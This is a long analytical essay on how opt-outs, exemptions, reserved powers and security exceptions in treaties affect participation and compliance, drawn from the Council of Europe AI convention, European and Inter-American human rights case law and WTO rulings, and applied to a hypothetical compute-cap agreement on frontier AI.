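In 2010, Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied a random sample of 142 treaties from the United Nations Treaty Series. According to Helfer, 60 percent contained an exit clause. That is about 86 treaties, which probably explains the 86 agreements in Finke's comparison of notice periods. The clauses most often required six or twelve months' notice. Helfer notes that most exit clauses do not require a state to justify leaving.

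Human rights agreements in the sample almost always had an exit clause, while more than half of the security agreements had none. One might expect the opposite if governments accepted dangerous commitments only with a way out. However, most of the treaties were between two states, where one party's exit ends the agreement, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in treaties with many parties. Because the sample covers only what drafters put into treaties, it doesn't show how many states would have refused to join without an exit clause.

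Helfer counted withdrawals and found that states rarely use these clauses. Some of those withdrawals may have been replacements, because certain treaties lapse for a state when it ratifies a newer one.

Most states that have a way out of a treaty don't take it, which seems reassuring for anyone who wants to offer Norland one. But a state may stay because the treaty requires nothing it would want to escape.

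### High compliance and light duties

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this problem in 1996, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* Other scholars had observed that states comply with most treaties most of the time, usually without the threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought. Downs and his colleagues replied that governments may prefer treaties that require little change. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states away from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs no enforcement because states gain little by breaking it. As depth increases, the temptation to cheat usually grows, and so does the punishment needed to deter it.

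Suppose that Norland, Eastmark and the other ten parties cap training runs at ten times the size of the largest run anyone is planning. For several years every party complies, inspectors find no violations, and no government uses its opt-outs. This record wouldn't show that opt-outs are harmless or that inspections are hardly necessary, because the cap hasn't yet required any party to give anything up.

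A broad opt-out can also make a demanding treaty shallow, because it removes the duty from the states that would have found it hardest to bear. The number of members doesn't reflect this. Suppose a strict agreement would attract states with 30 percent of the world's AI chips, and an exemption for security work would bring in others and raise the figure to 90 percent. If the members then class a third of their chips as security work, the agreement covers 60 percent of the world's chips, twice as many as without the exemption. If they class two thirds that way, it covers 30 percent, the same as without the exemption.

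This arithmetic assumes that companies don't move projects to avoid the cap. A company barred from running a large training job in its commercial data centre could run it under a defence contract instead. If all the projects the cap was meant to stop moved this way, the agreement would still cover many chips but would prevent almost none of the danger.

The correlations in the trade studies count against the claim that flexible treaties are always weak, since flexibility and deep commitments often occur together. But nobody can observe the same state facing the same treaty both with and without an opt-out. Thompson (2010) observes in *Rational design in motion*, a study of the climate regime, that research on treaty design has relied heavily on finished institutions as evidence for its models. However, a clause can match a model's prediction even if the negotiators copied it from an earlier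 treaty without much thought.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention is the only treaty devoted to AI that is meant to bind states in many regions. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Eleven non-members also took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Japan and Israel.

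The convention requires each party to keep its use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. It includes several kinds of opt-out.

| Subject | What the text provides | What it means for a frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| National security, Article 3(2) | A party need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests | A run for an intelligence service can stay outside |
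| National defence, Article 3(4) | Outside the convention's scope | A military run is outside |
| Research, Article 3(3) | Outside until the system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy | Much of the work before release is probably outside |
| Private companies, Article 3(1)(b) | Each party must address the risks, but chooses how | Depends on the government |
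| Federal states, Article 33 | A federal state may limit its duties to fit its division of powers, but its central government stays bound | Matters that fall to regional governments may stay outside |
| Other reservations, Article 34 | None allowed | No further opt-out by reservation |
| Withdrawal, Article 35 | At any time, on a little over three months' notice | A party could leave during a long run |

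The security exemption applies only to activities that are consistent with international law, including human rights law, and that respect the party's democratic institutions. The Council of Europe's explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, says the exemption applies whatever type of body does the work, so a private contractor can benefit from it. The convention still covers ordinary policing as long as national security isn't at stake, and it covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. If two parties disagree about what the exemption covers, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or find another peaceful means of settlement, but gives no court the power to decide.

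For private companies, a government must declare either that it will apply the convention's principles to them or that it will take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, the second option doesn't necessarily require new legislation, and voluntary measures can be enough. A government may change its declaration at any time.

The drafters could ban other reservations because they had already put the most important exceptions in the text. Norland could not make a reservation about home searches under this convention, but it would not need one, because the convention creates no international inspectors. Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports to a conference of the parties, which can make only non-binding recommendations.

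### Who has joined

A copy of the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* from 23 October 2026 lists 21 signatories and one ratification. The signatories are the EU, 15 Council of Europe members and five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June. The only ratification is the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May at a meeting in Moldova.

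A Council of Europe leaflet counts all G7 members among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU, because no EU member state has signed in its own name.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification would not count toward those three. Even if enough states ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* lists 16 countries and the EU as signatories after the first year. Four more countries have signed since then: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania.

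Three signatories have made declarations. The EU will use its AI Act, which it adopted almost two years before it ratified the convention, to apply the convention's principles to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Norway also chose to apply the principles to private companies. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" for them instead, and declared that the convention will not apply in Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regains control of it. No federal state has used the one reservation that the convention allows, though Canada, Switzerland and the United States could still do so when they ratify. They would also have to say then how they will deal with private companies.

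### What the exemptions bought

The common explanation is that the exemptions were needed to get many states to join. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, called them the usual exclusions needed to satisfy multiple nations in *The AI Convention*. The list of signatories gives this some support. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel all signed, and at least the first two would have been very unlikely to submit their intelligence services' use of AI to a European human rights treaty. The explanatory report states that the drafters included the federal reservation so that as many states as possible could join.

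The defence exclusion is weaker evidence of a bargain. The Council of Europe's founding statute already places national defence outside the organisation's work, and the drafters took their wording from it, so they would probably have excluded defence even if no government had asked. Many of the treaty's other final clauses, including those on withdrawal, follow the organisation's model text for treaties. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise stresses that negotiating within the Council of Europe affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private companies. The provisions on private companies look more like a concession, since according to press reports from early 2024, the American delegation was pressing to leave companies out unless a state opted in.

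The exemptions were also not enough to bring in Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru, which took part in the negotiations but have not signed. The defence exclusion cannot explain why Andorra, Iceland and Liechtenstein signed, since none of them has a standing army.

Light duties could explain many of the signatures equally well. According to the explanatory report, the convention isn't intended to create new human rights obligations, and parties may meet their duties with existing measures. The EU's declaration, for example, relies on a law that the EU had passed for its own reasons. By the measure that Downs and his colleagues used, the convention has so far been shallow for the EU.

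Signing also commits a state to little. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed but not ratified must only avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end even that duty by making clear that it won't ratify. More than two years after Vilnius, none of the states that signed has taken on the full obligations. Ratification is often slow, so this may change. But a government has little reason to spend parliamentary time on a treaty that has little effect, and if that explains the delay, more exemptions would not speed up ratification.

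The exemptions would matter much more in an agreement on frontier AI. A cap on training runs applies to systems before release, and the convention's research exemption excludes most such systems. Security ministries are among the most likely sponsors of the largest secret runs, and their work is exempt too. If Norland copied the convention's Article 3 into a compute agreement, it could attract the same signatories, but the cap could apply to very few of the runs it was written for.

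### Telling the two explanations apart

The convention combined wide exemptions with light duties from the start, so researchers can't tell from the number of signatures which of the two attracted states. The negotiating record could help. The Council of Europe (2023) published the draft that went into the third and final reading, and researchers could compare its article on scope with the final one. They would also need to know which delegations asked for each change and whether any had said they would otherwise stay out. If a government threatened to leave, got its exemption and then signed, that would be good evidence that exemptions bring states in, though the threat might have been a bluff.

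A later protocol would provide a clearer test. The convention's preamble mentions further instruments on specific issues, and some of the parties could draft one that extends the same light duties to national security uses. If the United Kingdom and Japan signed it, the exemption was probably not necessary to bring them into the convention. If they refused it but accepted a second protocol with heavier duties on civilian AI, the exemption would look decisive.

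Two further kinds of evidence depend on more states ratifying. The first is what they declare about private companies. If most choose "other appropriate measures" and list policies they already had, light duties are the better explanation for why they joined, but three declarations are too few to show a pattern. The second is whether parties change their laws after ratifying in ways that similar non-parties do not, which would count against the view that the duties were light.

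Other treaties combine features that the AI convention does not. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has intrusive inspections and bars reservations to its articles, although the Senate attached its own conditions. So a great power can join a treaty with heavy duties even without a broad exemption in the text.

Negotiators on frontier AI could collect some of this evidence before they settle the text by asking each government which of several versions it would ratify. The versions might include a strict cap with no security exemption, the same cap with a narrow exemption that a panel reviews, and the cap with a broad exemption. Governments would have reason to exaggerate their objections to get a better deal. They would have less reason to do so if any state using the exemption had to pay for it or accept another form of inspection. If negotiators put the broad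 exemption in the first draft, they would lose the chance to learn whether any state needed it.

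## Whether reserved powers stay unused: human rights courts

A negotiator who gives Norland an opt-out to get it to join will want to know how often Norland will use it. Governments usually describe such powers as a last resort. The European Convention on Human Rights is a good test of that description, because its parties accept the judgments of an international court as binding, yet several have claimed a right to refuse them. That court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, hears complaints against the 46 member states, mostly from individuals. Each state must abide by the final judgments in its own cases, and the Committee of Ministers, in which all the governments sit, checks that it does. The court can award compensation but can't strike down a national law, so the state must make any change to the law itself.

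### How the Strasbourg court defers

The Strasbourg court avoids many conflicts by deferring to national authorities. In 1971 British police seized copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a chapter on sex, and a court fined its publisher, Richard Handyside, for obscenity. In 1976 the Strasbourg court found no violation of his freedom of expression, although the book was on sale in much of Western Europe. It reasoned that European countries had no common view of morals and that national authorities knew their own societies better than international judges did. It therefore allowed those authorities some latitude, which it calls the margin of appreciation, but kept the final say on whether they had stayed within it.

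The margin of appreciation is wide where European practice varies or a government pleads national security. It narrows when a state interferes with someone's intimate life, and there is none for torture, which Article 3 of the Convention bans absolutely. A protocol in force since August 2021 added the margin to the Convention's preamble. The Strasbourg court decides how much latitude the margin gives a state, whereas a state with reserved review decides for itself.

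The Strasbourg court also defers to the EU, which has not joined the Convention although all its member states have. In 1993 Ireland impounded an aircraft that a Turkish charter company, Bosphorus, had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline. The ECJ confirmed that a Community regulation implementing UN sanctions required this. Bosphorus complained that Ireland had violated its property rights, and lost in June 2005. The Strasbourg court held that it would presume a state respects the Convention when the state does no more than EU law requires, because the EU's protection of fundamental rights is equivalent, meaning comparable, to the Convention's. Applicants can rebut the presumption by showing that protection was "manifestly deficient" in their case. This gives individuals more than *Solange II* did, since that ruling required them to show a general decline in protection. Six of the seventeen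 judges accepted the result but warned of double standards.

Later judgments set two conditions. EU law must have left the national authorities no discretion, and the EU's own system of judicial review must have had a proper chance to work, which can require the national court to consult the ECJ.

For almost sixteen years nobody rebutted the presumption. Then, on 25 March 2021, the Strasbourg court decided the cases of two Romanians, Bivolaru and Moldovan, whom France had handed over to Romania under European arrest warrants. It did not apply the presumption to Bivolaru, because the French judges had not asked the ECJ how his refugee status in Sweden affected the warrant, but he still lost. In Moldovan's case both conditions for the presumption held, but the French judges had surrendered him despite solid information that he would have less than three square metres of space in prison. The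 court found his protection manifestly deficient and France in breach of Article 3.

An AI inspectorate could treat national judges similarly. It could presume that Norland's courts handle its warrant requests properly, and object only when a refusal is manifestly deficient, for instance because the judge never looked at the evidence. But the EU received its presumption because it had a court and decades of case law that the Strasbourg court could examine. A state whose judges always side with the security ministry would have no claim to the same presumption.

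### Four reserves and how states used them

Germany, Britain and Russia have each claimed the final say under the European Convention on Human Rights, even though the European Court of Human Rights defers to states. Argentina has done the same under the American Convention on Human Rights.

| State | Who held the reserve | Who brought the question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2004 | Federal Constitutional Court | A father who wanted a Strasbourg judgment enforced | The court ruled for him and has not refused a judgment against Germany since |
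| Britain, 2005–2017 | Parliament | Prisoners who wanted to vote | Twelve years of refusal, then a small concession |
| Russia, 2015–2017 | Constitutional Court | The justice ministry | Two refusals within fourteen months of the enabling law |
| Argentina, 2017 | Supreme Court | The foreign ministry, which asked the court to comply | A refusal, then a compromise ten months later |

The German case began with Kazim Görgülü, a Turkish citizen in Germany whose son's mother had given the boy up for adoption at birth in 1999. In February 2004 the Strasbourg court held that Germany had violated Görgülü's right to family life by denying him custody and contact. The regional appeal court in Naumburg still refused him contact, reasoning that the judgment bound the German state but not its judges. On 14 October 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned that decision and held that German courts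 must take Strasbourg judgments into account. In the same ruling, it held that Germany could, exceptionally, decline to follow a treaty if that was the only way to avoid violating fundamental principles of its constitution. Görgülü won custody in 2008.

In later cases the German court made an effort to avoid using its reserved power. In 2009 the Strasbourg court ruled against Germany for extending an offender's preventive detention beyond the limit that applied when he was sentenced. The Constitutional Court had approved such extensions in 2004, but in 2011 it found the rules unconstitutional. It came closest to a conflict in 2018, when it upheld a ban on strikes by teachers with civil servant status, although Strasbourg rulings against Turkey suggested otherwise. The German judges argued that those rulings needed adapting to German conditions. The teachers took their case to Strasbourg and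 lost in December 2023, by sixteen votes to one.

Britain had no comparable doctrine, and its refusal to comply came from politicians. In October 2005 the Strasbourg court held by twelve votes to five, in a case brought by John Hirst, that Britain could not bar all convicted prisoners from voting. The ban covered some 48,000 people regardless of their offence or sentence. Parliament could have passed a narrower ban, but in February 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the existing law. British judges can declare a statute incompatible with the Convention but can't set it aside. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court refused the government's request to depart from the Strasbourg rulings, though it gave the prisoners before it no remedy.

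The Strasbourg court had already softened its position. In a 2012 Italian case, in which Britain intervened, it accepted a voting ban for people sentenced to three years or more and stressed that states had a wide margin of appreciation. In November 2017 the British government left the statute unchanged but proposed to let prisoners vote while on temporary release, which it expected to affect about a hundred people at a time, and to tell offenders clearly at sentencing that they would lose the vote. The Committee of Ministers accepted the proposal that December and closed the case a year later. Britain faced no penalty, and most prisoners still couldn't vote.

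Russia designed its reserved power to be used. Members of its parliament asked the Constitutional Court whether Russia had to obey Strasbourg judgments that conflicted with its constitution, and in July 2015 the court answered that it did not. The court cited the *Görgülü* decision and the British Supreme Court's 2013 judgment. It presented the British judgment as a rejection of Strasbourg's view, though the British judges had decided nearly the opposite. A law of December 2015 then let the Constitutional Court declare Strasbourg judgments unenforceable at the government's request.

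The justice ministry started with prisoner voting, where Russia had a respectable argument because the ban is in a chapter of the constitution that parliament can't amend. In April 2016 the Constitutional Court held that Russia could not give all prisoners the vote, but that parliament could reduce the number of people the ban affected. Russia later introduced a form of compulsory labour as an alternative to prison, and people serving that sentence could vote. The Committee of Ministers closed this case too, in 2019, leaving Russia in much the same position as Britain on this issue.

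The second refusal was more serious. In 2014 the Strasbourg court ordered Russia to pay almost €1.9 billion to the former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the tax authorities had driven into bankruptcy. In January 2017 Russia's Constitutional Court declared the award unenforceable, partly on the ground that compensating the owners of a company that had evaded taxes would be unfair to other taxpayers, although no article of the constitution expressly prohibited the payment. Russia never paid, and in 2020 it added the power to refuse to its constitution. The Council of Europe, which oversees the Convention, expelled Russia in March 2022 for invading Ukraine, so the other members never had to decide what to do about a party that kept such a power.

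Argentina belongs to the American Convention on Human Rights, which has its own court in San José. In 2011 that court held that Argentina had violated the freedom of expression of two journalists, Jorge Fontevecchia and Héctor D'Amico, by making them pay damages for reporting that President Carlos Menem had an unacknowledged son. It ordered Argentina to revoke the judgment against them. Argentina's Supreme Court refused on 14 February 2017, by four votes to one. It held that the San José court could find violations and award reparation but could not act as a further court of appeal by annulling a final judgment, and that the basic principles of Argentina's constitution forbade the Supreme Court to accept such an order.

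Argentina's Supreme Court had objected to one remedy, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found another. In October 2017 the Inter-American Court suggested that Argentina could leave the old judgment standing and add a note that the judgment violated the American Convention. The Supreme Court ordered such a note in December. Similarly, in 2020 the ECB and the German Constitutional Court found a step that satisfied the German court's objection and let both sides save face.

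### Who suspends rights in emergencies

The Convention has its own reserved power in Article 15, which lets a government derogate from, or suspend, some rights in war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The suspension must go no further than the situation strictly requires, the government must notify the Council of Europe, and it may never suspend the ban on torture. The American Convention and the UN's covenant on civil and political rights have similar clauses.

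*Emergency and Escape* (2011), by the political scientists Emilie Hafner-Burton and Christopher Fariss and the lawyer Laurence Helfer, examined which governments use these clauses. It statistically analysed worldwide data on states of emergency and derogations from 1976 to 2007. Stable democracies, and countries whose judges closely supervise the executive, were the most likely to derogate. The three explain this as a rational response to domestic pressure. They argue that governments facing voters and independent courts need legal cover for temporary restrictions, and that a derogation gives them time, while governments that fear neither can detain people without notifying anyone.

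Neumayer found the same pattern in human rights reservations. But a derogation shows only that a government filed a notice, and governments that file similar notices can behave very differently afterwards.

What happens after a state derogates depends partly on its courts. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, quashed the order because the government was not detaining British suspects who posed a similar threat. The derogation ended within months. Israel also has independent courts. It derogated from the UN covenant's rule on detention when it ratified in 1991, citing a state of emergency dating from 1948, and still relied on the derogation more than three decades later. The covenant requires governments to notify others when a derogation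 begins and ends, but sets no expiry date. Independent judges can remove a measure they find unjustified, but they are reluctant to tell a government that an emergency is over.

### Whether an unused reserve still has effects

A state may leave its reserved power unused because the international court has stopped making rulings the state would refuse to follow. If so, a low number of refusals would be a poor measure of how much the power weakens the common rules. Two studies look for evidence of this at the European Court of Human Rights.

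Governments began to criticise the Strasbourg court more openly in the 2000s, and from 2010 they held conferences on reforming it. Stiansen and Voeten (2020), in *Backlash and Judicial Restraint*, coded what each government demanded at these conferences and combined this with rulings up to 2019. They matched critical governments with similar uncritical ones and compared the court's rulings on each group before and after the criticism. If, to use invented figures, the share of rulings that found a violation fell from 60 to 45 percent for the critics and from 60 to 55 percent for the others, the method would attribute 10 points of the critics' 15-point fall to the criticism and the other 5 to changes that affected both groups.

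One study found that the Strasbourg court issued fewer violation judgments against established democracies that had criticised it. Governments had also begun to nominate more deferential judges, but the effect appeared even when the judges stayed the same. The proposed explanation is that the court depends on democracies for support and loses less legitimacy by accommodating them than by accommodating autocrats.

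The design deals well with trends that affected every country, but governments do not criticise at random. Those that complained most loudly about Strasbourg may also have been those whose judges were learning to reason as it does. If so, a court that found fewer violations would be rewarding better national reasoning, much as the German court rewarded the Community in 1986. Distinguishing this from a response to criticism would require evidence about the quality of the national judgments.

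In *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe*, Helfer and Voeten (2022) summarise a second study, first published in 2020. The Strasbourg court has never expressly overturned a precedent in a government's favour, so they looked for judges who accused their colleagues of doing it quietly. They read the separate opinions in the nearly 400 judgments that the Grand Chamber, the court's 17-judge panel for major cases, gave between 1999 and 2018. At least one such accusation appeared in 24 percent of judgments from 1999 to 2005 and in 40 percent, or 56 judgments, from 2012 to 2018. The increase remained after they controlled for signs that the cases had become harder or more contested.

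Helfer and Voeten acknowledge that dissenting judges have reasons to exaggerate. Accusing the majority of betraying precedent makes a dissent more forceful, and the majority may honestly think it has only clarified the law. Other scholars reject the conclusion. They point out that the governments collectively endorsed the court's approach to rights at the same conferences, and object to the suggestion that judges changed the law by stealth. Accusations have become more common, but this could be because the majority is more cautious, the minority is more combative, or both.

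Yildiz and Yüksel (2025), in *International Courts and Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash*, argue that a court under pressure may also hold back selectively, on the issues that matter most politically. If that is right, averages across all cases would understate the retreat, because ordinary disputes would show little of it.

The findings suggest a risk for an AI inspectorate. Inspectors who know that one large state might invoke its constitution could stop making difficult requests of that state, while Norland, which has less leverage, would still be inspected in full. Neither state would have refused a request, so the agreement's record would show perfect compliance by both.

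### From the letter of nine to Chişinău

Migration has since become the main subject of dispute. In May 2025 nine governments published a joint letter complaining that the Strasbourg court's case law on migration placed "too many limits on the ability of States to decide whom to expel", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure*. ADF International, a legal campaign group, lists the nine as Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. By December the group had grown to 27 governments, which met at an informal conference in Strasbourg and signed a statement calling for a rebalancing of rights, according to BIICL's *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration*.

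On 15 May 2026 the foreign ministers of all 46 Council of Europe states adopted a non-binding declaration by consensus in Chişinău, Moldova. EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation* reproduces the text. The ministers asserted an "undeniable sovereign right" to control who enters and stays, subject to the Convention. They recalled that national authorities have a wide margin on national security, and that the Strasbourg court should have strong reasons before replacing a national court's balancing of interests with its own. They kept the ban on torture and inhuman treatment absolute, but wanted the threshold for inhuman treatment to stay "high and constant" to avoid unnecessarily restricting expulsions.

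The ministers reaffirmed that each state has an "unconditional obligation" to abide by final judgments in its own cases. They asked for a wider margin of appreciation, which Strasbourg controls, and did not claim a reserved power, outside Strasbourg's control, to refuse judgments.

Commentators disagree about how much this matters. Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's commissioner for human rights, called the path from the letter to the declaration "deeply concerning", but was relieved that all the governments had reaffirmed the Convention. Jha (2026), in *Soft Words, Hard Borders*, argues that the declaration does not formally change the law but is meant to influence how judges interpret it. Strasbourg Observers (2026) pointed out that the Strasbourg court decides how much weight such a text has.

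A state without a reserved power can still threaten to leave a treaty. Major British parties were calling for Britain to leave the Convention, and the British government argued that the declaration would end those calls, according to Verfassungsblog's *Shopping Lists and Steppingstones* (2026).

The first major test came on 24 November 2026, when the Grand Chamber decided three cases about people from Afghanistan, Iraq and Cuba who had tried to enter Poland, Latvia and Lithuania from Belarus in 2021 and 2022. All three states had signed the letter of nine. Belarus had encouraged or forced migrants across the border to destabilise its neighbours, a practice that governments call the instrumentalisation of migration. The three states' border guards sent people back without examining their requests for protection.

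In *A.R. and Others v. Poland* and *H.M.M. and Others v. Latvia*, the European Court of Human Rights held that states may restrict entry and even close their borders, but that the ban on inhuman treatment still applies. The Court then limited who could benefit from the ban in practice. Heri (2026) explains in *On Instrumentalizing Migration* that the Court used the idea of vulnerability to separate people entitled to an individual assessment from those who were not.

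| Case | Who won | Who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | An applicant whom Poland removed while a Strasbourg order protected him | – |
| Latvia | The children and the family members with them | The other adults |
| Lithuania | Nobody | The Cuban applicants, by eleven votes to six |

The outcome fits the theory of selective restraint, since few subjects matter more to these governments. But the timing is weak evidence that their campaign caused it. The judges heard the cases in February 2025, three months before the letter, and deliberated while the campaign went on. The Grand Chamber had already narrowed protection in 2020, when it ruled for Spain against two men who had climbed a border fence as part of a large group. Heri also notes that the judges defined instrumentalisation slightly more narrowly than the ministers had. And the governments did not win on every point, since Poland lost on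 the duty to obey the court's urgent orders, which concerns the court's own authority.

### The clause or the court

The German and Russian reserved powers come close to a controlled comparison. Both courts held that a state may refuse an international judgment that conflicts with its constitution, and the Russian court cited the German one. Over the following years, the German court found ways to comply while the Russian court found two grounds for refusal, so the wording of the doctrine can't explain the difference.

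Judicial independence probably explains much of the difference between Russia and Germany. Russia's president nominates the Constitutional Court's judges and, since 2009, its chair, whom the judges used to elect. The court had little room to refuse the justice ministry over Yukos, a case in which the state had a great deal of money and prestige at stake. But the two countries also faced different demands. Strasbourg asked Russia to pay €1.9 billion and to ignore an explicit article of its constitution, and it has asked neither of Germany. A German court might also have used its reserved power if it had faced such a demand.

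Procedure also mattered. In Germany, the question reached the court because a father wanted a judgment enforced, and the government could not ask the court to release it from one. Russia's law let the government do so, and the Polish prime minister's request in K 3/21 worked in much the same way. A reserved power that a government can invoke at will is likely to be used more than one that arises only when someone brings a lawsuit, even if the judges are equally independent.

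Argentina and Britain show the limits of the argument from independence. Argentina's Supreme Court acted independently when it refused to comply, since the foreign ministry had asked it to, but it refused on a narrow ground that left room for a settlement. Britain's courts were among the most independent in Europe, but this made little difference because Parliament held the reserved power. A legislature doesn't have to give reasons or hear the other side, and it can keep refusing for as long as its voters approve.

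Independent courts also depend on governments to obey their rulings. Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled twice in favour of Şerafettin Can Atalay, a lawyer who won a seat in parliament in 2023 while in detention, and ordered his release. The authorities kept him in prison, and the European Court of Human Rights has since found several violations. If such a court ruled in favour of an AI inspectorate, the inspectors might still be denied access.

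Four countries are too few to prove a rule, but in these cases judicial independence and the wording of the clause seem to affect different things. Independent judges may still use a reserved power, but they tend to do so on grounds the other side can answer. The clause determines who may invoke the power and for how long, and judicial independence can't make up for flaws in those terms, as Israel's derogation shows. Negotiators can set both terms without having to certify that any country's courts are independent. They could allow only a person whose rights a search affects to bring a case, and make each refusal lapse after a few months unless the court renews it.

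The first of these terms would be weaker for AI than for human rights. Görgülü was the German government's opponent, so the government could not use his lawsuit to disguise a refusal it wanted. An AI inspection may affect the rights of the company that owns the data centre. If Norland's security ministry is that company's largest customer, the ministry wouldn't need to invoke the reserve, because the company would sue to block the inspection.

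## Who decides when a reservation applies: the WTO security exception

Suppose Norland's security ministry invokes the reserve and tells the inspectorate that opening a certain data centre would endanger the country. Either the ministry decides whether its claim is accepted, despite its interest in the answer, or an outside panel with no stake decides without seeing the ministry's secrets, which might settle the question. Governments have argued over this choice in trade law since 1947, and WTO panels ruled on it seven times between 2019 and 2022.

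### What Article XXI leaves to the state

Article XXI of the GATT, which is now part of WTO law, lets a member depart from its trade commitments to protect its security.

| Part | What the member may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Withhold information | It considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests |
| (b)(i) | Take action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests | The action relates to nuclear materials |
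| (b)(ii) | The same | The action relates to trade in arms, or in goods that supply a military establishment |
| (b)(iii) | The same | It acts in time of war "or other emergency in international relations" |
| (c) | Carry out its duties under the UN Charter | The duties serve international peace and security |

Lawyers call an exception self-judging when the state that invokes it decides whether it applies. The words "which it considers" make paragraph (b) at least partly self-judging, but how much they leave to the state is disputed. Suppose Norland bans Eastmark's cheese during a quarrel over fishing rights. On the broad reading, Norland decides both that the quarrel is an emergency and that the ban is necessary, leaving a panel nothing to examine. On the narrow reading, a panel decides whether the quarrel is an emergency. Norland decides whether its security requires the ban only if the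 panel finds an emergency.

For seventy years no panel had to decide who judges when the security exception applies. Until 1989 a GATT member could block a complaint against itself or restrict what a panel might examine. When the United States imposed an embargo on Nicaragua in 1985, it agreed to a panel only on terms that barred the panel from judging its security claim. According to an appendix to the WTO's report on *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Nicaragua called it absurd to suggest that it could threaten the United States. The American delegation answered that the GATT had no competence in such matters and would handle trade less effectively if it debated them.

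Governments were mostly careful with the exception in those years. A few stretched it, as Sweden did in 1975 when it set quotas on shoe imports, arguing that a country needs its own footwear industry in an emergency. It dropped the quotas two years later. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes seven decades of self-restraint followed by a recent proliferation of trade restrictions on security grounds. Invocations are hard to count because a government can notify a measure without provoking any debate, or act without naming the article it relies on. There were no rulings on the exception before 2019 and seven in the next four years.

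### Russia – Traffic in Transit

The first WTO panel ruling on the security exception came in a case Ukraine brought against Russia. In 2016 Russia required Ukrainian road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to detour through Belarus, and banned some goods from crossing its territory at all. Russia barely defended these measures under the trade rules. It argued that an emergency had existed since 2014 and that the panel had no jurisdiction to look further. The United States, a third party, also opposed review. It accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but called the claim "non-justiciable", on the grounds that no legal criteria exist for judging what a state considers necessary to its security.

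In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the WTO panel rejected both arguments. It conceded that, grammatically, "which it considers" could cover everything in paragraph (b). But it reasoned that the three subparagraphs limit the state's discretion, and they could not do so if the state also decided whether they applied.

The panel found support in the records of 1947, when American officials drafted the exception. According to the lawyer Kenneth Vandevelde's study of the delegation's internal minutes, the War Department's representative wanted each state to interpret the exception for itself. Others feared that some countries would abuse this, and one said it would be "far better to abandon all work on the Charter". The opponents won the vote. Other governments never saw those minutes, so the public record is better evidence of what everyone agreed. When the Dutch delegate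 asked what the exception covered, an American replied that wording it too broadly "would permit anything under the sun". But he also thought nobody could deny a state at war the right to determine its own security interests.

The panel divided the decision between itself and Russia.

| Question | Who answers it | The answer in Russia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency? | The panel | Yes, since the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict |
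| Did the state act during it? | The panel | Yes, between 2014 and 2016 |
| Which essential security interests were at stake? | The state, in good faith | Russia said very little, but enough |
| Could the measures be meant to protect them? | The panel, which asks only whether this is implausible | Not implausible, since the measures restricted traffic across the border affected by the conflict |
| Were the measures necessary? | The state alone | No review |

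The panel defined an emergency as open or latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes don't count. Good faith bars a state from relabeling a commercial interest as a security interest to escape its obligations. The further a situation is from war, the more precisely the state must explain what it is protecting.

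Russia explained almost nothing. It asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, refugees and foreign sanctions, then pointed to a document in which Ukraine itself had mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the war in the east. The panel accepted this because the situation was so close to an actual war, and Russia won. It also considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency, so a state can rely on a crisis it caused.

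Since Russia won, it had no reason to defy the ruling, and WTO members adopted the report that April. The German Constitutional Court had established its power similarly in 1974, when it claimed the right to review Community rules but upheld the one under which the grain trader had lost its deposit. Neither decision showed what would happen if the reviewing body ruled against a powerful party.

### The rulings against Saudi Arabia and the United States

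In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut off relations with Qatar. A pirate service called beoutQ then began rebroadcasting the channels of beIN, a Qatari sports network, and beIN could not get Saudi lawyers to act for it. Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which contains the same security exception.

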